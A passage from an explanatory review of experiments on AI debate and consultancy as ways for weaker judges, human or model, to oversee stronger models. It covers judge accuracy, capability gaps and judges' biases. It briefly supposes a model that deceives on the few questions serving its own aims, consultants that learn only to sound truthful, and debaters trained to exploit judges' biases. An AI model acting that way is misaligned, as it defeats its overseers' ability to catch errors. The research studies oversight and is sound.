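That is higher than the 84% that Michael and colleagues measured for debate, even though neither the judge nor the consultant has improved. A judge who always believed this consultant would be right even more often, 95% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tested, but this result, too, is for consultants whose answers were assigned at random.

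Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post, that overseers can let even an untrustworthy AI choose its answer if they train it to be as convincing as possible. This works if the truth is usually the easiest thing to argue for convincingly. Khan replied that non-expert judges find it very hard to tell truth from lies when they hear only one side. He could write a plausible argument that $\sqrt{3}$ is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge might accept whichever one they read, whereas a judge who read both would have to compare them and choose.

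They disagree about what a consultant would learn to argue for. Commenting on the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger said his main question was whether an AI trained to convince does best by defending what it believes to be true. He noted that answering this would probably require training models, which that study did not attempt.

An assigned consultant stands for an adviser whose honesty the overseer can't establish, which is a good reply to the complaint that it is wrong unrealistically often. Michael and colleagues described assigned consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound truthful. A participant in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* accepted that open consultancy is more realistic in some ways, but wanted to test the adversarial case because oversight is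 meant to handle it. The one-adviser format itself is realistic, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

Having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time is nevertheless a convention, not an estimate of how often a real adviser would mislead. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, as Michael and colleagues did, is more informative. In the example above, debate at 84% accuracy beats a consultant who is right less than 80% of the time and loses to one who is right more often. Overseers could then choose between debate and consultancy based on how much they trust the model. However, a model with its own aims might be right on nearly all routine questions and wrong on the few where deception serves those aims, so its average accuracy could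 be a poor guide.

A tougher comparison for debate is double consultancy, in which two consultants defend opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so the judge gets both sides but no rebuttals. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, one-turn debate was no better than double consultancy at first and did better only as training progressed. Some of the benefit that early studies attributed to debate may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides.

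### Fetching a passage and exposing bad reasoning

On these questions, a debater helps mainly by finding a passage that settles the answer. Khan and colleagues examined debates that human judges had got wrong and found that in 67% of them the debater with the right answer had used poor quotations. Often that debater never quoted a line in the story that would have settled the question. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key passage from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests on long documents, likewise reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions.

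A debater who finds the relevant passage helps an overseer who has no time to read everything. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the quotations revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The traveller considering Bali could likewise benefit from a debater who quotes the passport office's current waiting time. But this works only if both debaters can quote a record that the judge can trust, and if a few lines of it will reveal the flaw. There may be no such record for a prediction about what a new plan will cause.

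A judge who already has all the facts needs a different kind of help. If the flaw is a bad inference from a plan, the critic has to explain why the inference fails, and the judge has to follow the explanation. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the QuALITY design, argues that hiding the text makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. Khan and colleagues' quotation test provides evidence against this, since their judge did best when the debaters offered no reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the concern that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how well these experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

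Khan and colleagues chose to hide the text from the judge after debate had failed in other set-ups. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, debate beat the single-model methods on only one of ten sets of questions. Arguments from GPT-4 also did not improve the exam answers of Claude 2, a weaker model. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit, and that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters could ignore the debate and work out the answer itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that results without hidden information have remained mixed since then.

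## Debates in which the judge sees the same material as the debaters

A judge that can't read the story needs the debaters even if it reasons as well as they do. Debate faces a harder test when the judge can read everything, because it then has to improve on the judge's own reasoning. A debate that makes a wrong answer sound plausible can leave such a judge worse off than having no help. The judge is also in much the same position as an overseer who can read an AI's whole plan but can't tell whether it will work.

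The most important comparison is with the judge answering directly, because a judge that can see the whole problem may already be right most of the time. In the hidden-text experiments, a judge without help was close to guessing, so almost any relevant quotation improved its accuracy.

Debaters may know more than the judge even when they all see the same material. For example, a debater answering a chemistry exam question may remember a fact that the judge never learned. Logic puzzles and short programs come closer to isolating the ability to reason.

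### Nine sets of questions and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with direct answering on 128 questions from each of nine sets. They reduced the choices for each question to the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. For three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. For five others, which the researchers call closed tasks, the judge and debaters saw only the question and the two answers. Those five sets covered general exam subjects, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth set included images that the judge and debaters could all see.

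Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models took turns as the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

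Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout, but it clearly beat direct answering only when the judge lacked the article. Every judge still did best when it simply read the article.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the closed tasks. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as capable as itself. One of the two informative judges improved slightly with debate, but the p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons. The other did not improve significantly. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images, and debate made no significant difference there.

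The researchers suspect that the judges lacked practice. Developers train models to answer questions and select training methods by how well the models answer them, but they train few models to judge debates. Training in judging might therefore help. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and neither did letting debaters choose their best argument from four.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference to its accuracy or lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges relied on their own reasoning over the better reasoning in the debate. If so, telling a judge to check the arguments can make its verdicts less accurate when it isn't good enough at checking.

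The debaters' persuasiveness also made less difference to the judge's accuracy than it had in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on the tasks with a hidden article, but on closed tasks, both the debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy varied less. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, training for honesty may have made the debaters worse at defending wrong answers.

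All the judges were models, and they may be poor stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports such a difference between people and weaker models.

### When the model chooses which answer to defend

Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when a model argues for the answer it believes. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then reused the existing debates, treating the debater who had defended the model's answer as the one who had chosen its side. The opponent was a copy of the same model defending the other answer. The model's choice was right for 88% of the questions with articles, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of those with images.

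In open consultancy, judges mostly agreed with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges somewhat less accurate when the consultant was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

These effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. After consultancy, the judge accepts 76 of the 84 right answers and 11 of the 16 wrong ones, so 81 of its verdicts are correct. After debate, it accepts 69 of the right answers and 7 of the wrong ones, so 78 verdicts are correct. Debate lowers the judge's accuracy but prevents four wrong approvals. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, each wrong approval trains the model to repeat a mistake.

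In the experiment, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate on the questions with hidden articles. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did worse with debate. An overseer would therefore prefer debate mainly where approving a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

Judges were also worse at noticing a consultant's own mistakes than at noticing wrong answers the researchers had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because models make mistakes on harder questions, whereas researchers can assign a wrong answer to an easy question. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore overstate how well a judge would catch natural errors, much as tests with planted flaws can overstate a critic's recall.

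### One model answers and another checks

The clearest positive result for debates in which the judge sees the material comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), where judges assess a single answer instead of choosing between two. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The two then make two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time in each round, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Both debaters can win, because a critic that agrees with a correct solution is also right.

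The comparison condition is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This avoids the usual objection to assigned consultants.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one, and only an exactly correct grid counts. The wrong solutions were the models' own natural errors, but the researchers still knew which solutions were wrong.

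Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of two such scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 score is 0.75 for correct answers (precision 60%, recall 100%) and 0 for wrong ones, because it identified none. Its macro-F1 is 0.375, or 37.5 points out of 100.

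| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points (95% interval) | Wrong verdicts, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 19.5%, 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 19.2%, 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 30.3%, 19.3% |
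| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 18.1%, 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 23.6%, 22.4% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

A reader of the researchers' post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that F1 might favour debate because a judge can score higher by spreading its verdicts more evenly. The objection has some force, since in the example with 60 correct answers, a judge that approves 90% of answers at random has an expected macro-F1 of about 44, compared with about 49.5 for one that approves half at random. The researchers replied that accuracy would be biased the other way, in favour of consultancy, because judges tend to agree with a consultant. In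 the three pairings where macro-F1 rose, the judges also became more accurate, with the share of wrong verdicts falling by between 7 and 11 points.

Most of this improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often, while their rate of rejecting correct answers changed by less than three points. These points are shares of all answers, so they understate the change among wrong answers. In the first Qwen pairing, about 26% of answers were wrong, and the judge endorsed roughly 61% of those after consultancy and 33% after debate. For Opus, the share was still about 47% after debate, down from about 70% after consultancy.

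The critics' own verdicts help explain why. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with 78% of the wrong answers, and 97% of its disagreements were justified. The corresponding figures were 73% and 85% for Qwen3.5-122B, and only 49% but 92% for Opus 4.6. A verdict counted as right even if the critic misidentified the flaw.

Unjustified disagreements made up 3.0% to 10.7% of all answers on code, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think an invented rule for a puzzle is hard to reconcile with several examples, whereas an invented account of what a program does can easily look plausible to a judge that doesn't run it. In one case, Qwen3.5-122B, acting as the critic, traced a correct program without running it, skipped a step that reduces a counter, and reported that the program fails. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

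The results also depend on whether the answer key is correct. In earlier experiments by the same team on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges endorsed 90% of the supposedly wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates including the start and end dates. Both debaters produced ten entries for 1 to 10 January and the judge approved, but the test required nine. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. These problems were a good reason to switch to tasks with more reliable answers, but the positive results therefore come from tasks chosen after debate had failed on BigCodeBench.

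### What the rebuttals added

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. In the three successful pairings, this worked as well as the full debate. The judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the differences in macro-F1 were within the noise.

In the weaker Qwen pairing, rebuttals moved 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but the judge became no more accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from additional rounds, though they used older models and assigned debaters the answers they defended. There is therefore little evidence that adding rebuttals to critique helps a judge who can see the problem, at least when the models have not been trained to debate.

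With the larger Qwen models, the shorter version also used about half as many tokens per problem as the full debate, and with the Opus models it cost about \$0.76 per puzzle instead of \$1.55. Using the computation for a second consultant did not help. When two consultants independently solved a programming problem and each defended its own solution, the judge did no better than with one consultant in the first Qwen pairing and significantly worse in the weaker pairing.

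Rebuttals may still be useful in training. A debater trained against an opponent that can reply may learn to avoid claims the opponent can refute, but the models in these experiments were not trained this way.

### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of just repeating it.

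In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's macro-F1 was clearly higher than that of a judge who saw only the solution. It was slightly lower in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points higher in the weaker Qwen pairing. All five debater models were better at classifying solutions than at producing them, including the two whose debates didn't help. So the fact that checking is easier than solving isn't enough to make a critic useful. Checking is easier for the judge too, and the judge may already do it as well as the critic does.

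To find out whether judges checked, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of their correct verdicts.

| Judge | Checked the answer itself, after consultancy | Checked the answer itself, after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

One programming problem shows how checking can help. The task is to build a tree with $n$ nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number $s$. The sum is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root, which gives $n + (n - 1) = 2n - 1$. The proposed program used $n$ as its lower limit for $s$, which is too low. Judging without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge confirmed it and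 tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, a case neither debater had run. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so the program should have answered "no".

The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a simpler objection. The critic correctly said that a program fails when its input is 0, but misstated what the program prints. The judge replied that the program treats 0 as a special case, which it does not, and prints the right answer. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

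The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are very few for testing this explanation. If the size of the critic's lead had nothing to do with the benefit of debate, the three largest leads would still fall in the three successful pairings one time in ten. The critic's lead and the judge's checking also failed in the same two pairings, so the comparison can't show whether either would have been enough alone. It also doesn't rule out general ability as the explanation, because among the three pairings tested on code, debate helped only the one with the most capable debaters and judge.

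Changing only the judge gives better evidence. Elasky and colleagues took the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B and replaced the smaller judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself. The judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, but after debate it stayed at about 83, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. One would expect this result if the critic helps by being better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

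The prompt had a similar effect. The original included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through the solution independently. When there was no critic, these instructions sometimes led Qwen3.5-35B to reject correct programs. Removing them raised its macro-F1 after consultancy to 77.4 but barely changed its score after debate, so the gain fell to 7.3. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that worsened the judge's performance when it had no critic. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may also be too high.

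The evidence about checking is weaker. A single model classified the judges' behaviour, and no human verified its classifications. The drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't prove that gpt-oss-20B would have benefited from checking more. Its critic was no better than the judge, so there was little to gain. The original prompt had also told this judge to verify claims independently, so an instruction alone doesn't ensure that a judge will.

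A weaker judge has more to gain from a good critic but is less able to check what the critic says, so debate should help most when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues' results on closed tasks fit this. Their weakest judge and the judge equal to the debaters both did worse with debate, while one of the two judges in between did better. However, Elasky and colleagues caution that their explanation doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned answers.

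### How the judge does as the gap grows

Whether debate can help oversee much more capable systems depends on how large a capability gap between judge and debaters it can bridge. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) address the limits of the method in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a judge's success from the size of the capability gap.

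Engels and colleagues measured the general ability of 13 models by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In each debate, two models defended assigned answers over three rounds, and a third model judged. The questions came from four sets, with 20 from each. Two of the sets, on common misconceptions and formal logic, had no article that only the debaters could read. On both of these, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters.

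That is good news if developers can keep improving the judge. But a more capable judge would also answer more of these questions correctly without a debate, so the trend doesn't show how much the debate contributed.

The researchers then fitted lines to the ratings and used them to calculate how often oversight would succeed. They allowed for oversight in several steps, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, and chose the number of steps that worked best. With a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Elasky and colleagues cite debate as the most successful of the four oversight methods in this study, but it was the only one with a 50% floor.

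The 51.7% is also an extrapolation. The weakest and strongest models in the experiment were 274 points apart, so no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines stay straight beyond that range, and even within it the lines are uncertain because each set had only 20 questions.

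## How human judges' beliefs and biases affect the verdict

Pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Suppose the judge is a traveller who is certain that a new passport takes two weeks. If a critic correctly says that it now takes two months, the traveller may still book the flight. Elasky and colleagues think judges must check critics' claims for critics to help. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, could stop judges from doing so.

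A debate can also talk a judge out of a correct belief. Let $a$ be the share of judges who are right beforehand, $g$ the share of those who give up the right answer, and $c$ the share of the others who correct their mistake. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1 - g) + (1 - a)c.$$

If 60 of 100 judges start out right, 10% of those 60 give up the right answer, and 40% of the other 40 correct their mistake, then 54 + 16 = 70 end up right. The final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a procedure corrects errors or protects correct beliefs.

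### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited judges who already had strong opinions. They selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges assessed factual claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. A typical claim is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

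Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or one copy that argued for an assigned side, which was the wrong side about half of the time. Afterward, they answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
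|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by 4.7 points among sceptics, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so the difference between them comes from the consultancies. When judges started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept their answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

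The sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general view of the pandemic had not made them much less accurate on these claims. Initial answers that were wrong but given with at least 70% confidence are a better test of whether debate can correct a firm belief. Debate corrected 33.3% of them and consultancy 41.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The advantage of debate again depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. At those rates, judges would have been as accurate with a consultant who was right 70% of the time as they were with debate. A real adviser might be right more often than that, but judges may find its own mistakes harder to spot than wrong answers a consultant was assigned to defend, as Kenton and colleagues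 found with model judges.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than that after debate, and it was misleading after consultancy.

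The first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested climate claims only on model judges. The final version added human judges for these claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two topics, COVID-19 and climate. Since the overall advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, the advantage on climate claims was probably closer to 4 points.

### Judges with weak beliefs about unfamiliar science

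Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, including quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They expected people's beliefs about these topics to be weaker than their beliefs about COVID-19, which most people have heard a lot about. Participants first said which of two general statements was true, for example whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements. In the supersonic aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one was that the country had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

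Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancies, one copy defended an assigned statement and answered the participant's questions. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and each judged one question.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate on the question they had to answer (p = .028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

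The low starting accuracy is partly a result of the design. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, and wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general belief. Before the debate, people in the debate group with a false general belief chose the true specific statement only 20% of the time. The design doesn't explain why the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left the debate group with more errors to correct.

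The final figure of 57.6% also doesn't establish that people judge better than chance after a debate. Guessing between two statements would give 50%, and with 92 people the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%. People who began with a false general belief improved, but only to 44.4%.

The paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A significant change in one condition but not in the other doesn't show that the conditions differ. In the published percentages, final accuracy is 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a rough 95% interval from −6 to 24. Accuracy improved by 18.8 points more with debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36, but this comparison favours the group that began with more errors.

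The answers that people changed give better evidence for debate. The table shows them beside those of the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study.

| Judges | Procedure | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 11% (4 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |
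| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |

In both studies, judges corrected about as many of their mistakes with consultancy as with debate, but they gave up far more right answers with consultancy. An opponent therefore seems to help mainly by stopping a misleading adviser from persuading a judge who was already right. Judges who read a debate gave up 11% of their right answers, whereas they would have given up about half if they had simply guessed again.

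Judges' confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than after debate (from 58 to 68), even though only debate improved their accuracy. Confidence after a debate was still somewhat informative. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the question in groups, the most confident verdicts were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all verdicts. Khan and colleagues' judges had been right far more often when they felt confident, but they could rely on verified quotations.

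Carro and colleagues' debaters also had to keep their arguments consistent with the general belief they were assigned. The debater defending the false statement about US policy therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed, while its opponent pointed to the Concorde. A debater free to choose a subtler defence might have been harder to refute. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them.

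### Judges who know the model is usually right

Overseers will often know which answer a capable model gave before they start checking it, and they may have good reason to expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* (2025), telling participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In both experiments it was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who always accepted its answer would score 75%.

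In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-turn debate.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. The arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer. Participants who had read them raised the odds they gave that answer about threefold on average, compared with fivefold for the others. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read the arguments were also more accurate than the others on the questions the model had got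 wrong.

Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, participants caught the model in a contradiction or combined information from several questions. Looking for contradictions would work poorly against a model whose false claims are consistent with each other, whether they are lies or sincere errors.

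The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a GPT-4-written list of things to check. These lists resemble critiques that raise questions without asserting a flaw.

The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73% and people without them scored 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

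After researching a question, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second group of recruits, who were offered a \$15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, in which people who find support for one of the model's claims become more confident in its conclusion. Another possible explanation is that the web is misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. A study with more than ten people could separate these explanations by comparing people's confidence when they research the same questions with and without seeing the model's answer.

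These results also cast doubt on an early encouraging finding about human oversight. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people using a model did better on exam questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that some participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to be able to evaluate the model's reasoning, and it becomes less useful as models learn more.

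When the study appeared, its researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' experiment isn't such a test, because they assigned the consultant's answers instead of letting it choose them.

### Persuasion that adds no evidence

Rhetoric can also sway judges. In a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changing the rhetoric but not the evidence moved verdicts by 8.6 points on average (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

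Rahman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models were highly persuasive in one-on-one conversations, especially when they tailored their arguments to the listener's background. The debaters in the experiments on prior beliefs were ordinary models following instructions, but a model trained to win might learn to exploit judges' biases, a form of judge hacking.

### Panels of judges

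If judges make different mistakes, a vote among several of them might cancel some out. Suppose that three judges are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another. The majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1 - p) = p^2(3 - 2p).$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is 64.8%, so voting helps. For $p = 0.4$ it is 35.2%, so voting makes a biased group worse.

After their experiments, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting, because individual judges in those experiments were right between 54% and 63% of the time after reading it. The majority vote after the debate was right 83.3% of the time in groups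 where most members had begun with a true general belief, and 41.7% where most had begun with a false one.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion could lower accuracy when the judges were copies of one model. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to hold different general beliefs, fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. The drop came from panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief. In discussions that didn't require consensus, judges who disagreed with the majority changed their answers about three times as often as the others. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the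 rules tested.

Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports using varied judges, but Carro and colleagues had also given the judges different demographic descriptions, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. They did not test simple voting in mixed panels, which would take less computation than discussion.

### Models as stand-ins for people

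Kenton et al., Engels et al. and Elasky et al. all used models as judges, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Carro et al. showed the same kind of debate to human and model judges and got different results from the two groups.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
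| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below .01 |

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy may be due to chance. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and a direct test found no difference between the two procedures.

The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they could learn less from a debate than people did. The order of the arguments strongly influenced some small models. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. An experiment that always put the same side first could therefore make debate appear to greatly improve or greatly reduce such a judge's accuracy.

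Carro and colleagues tried to make models resemble biased people by telling them to hold each false general belief. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Accuracy among people who actually held the false belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Whether debate appeared to correct or reinforce false beliefs thus depended on which model played the judge. The prompt told models both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

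Rahman and colleagues gave models the beliefs and demographic profiles of particular human judges. These models were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a profile. The researchers see this as a sign that such models could make good supervisors. But the gap in accuracy between these models and people also makes them a poor tool for predicting how the people they imitate will judge.

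Results from model judges can still help researchers choose which procedures to test on people. They also apply directly when a model will give the verdicts, as in a training run that needs far more judgements than people could supply. But when a person will make the final decision on a plan, success or failure with model judges doesn't settle whether debate will help, so researchers need to repeat the experiment with people whose beliefs they have measured beforehand.

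## What happens when critics and debaters are trained to win

Most experiments on critique and debate use fixed models that haven't been trained to persuade the experiment's judge. A debater in training is rewarded whenever that judge accepts its argument, even if the argument is unsound. Training therefore pushes the debater toward arguments that exploit the judge's errors, including errors that a test with a fixed model may miss.

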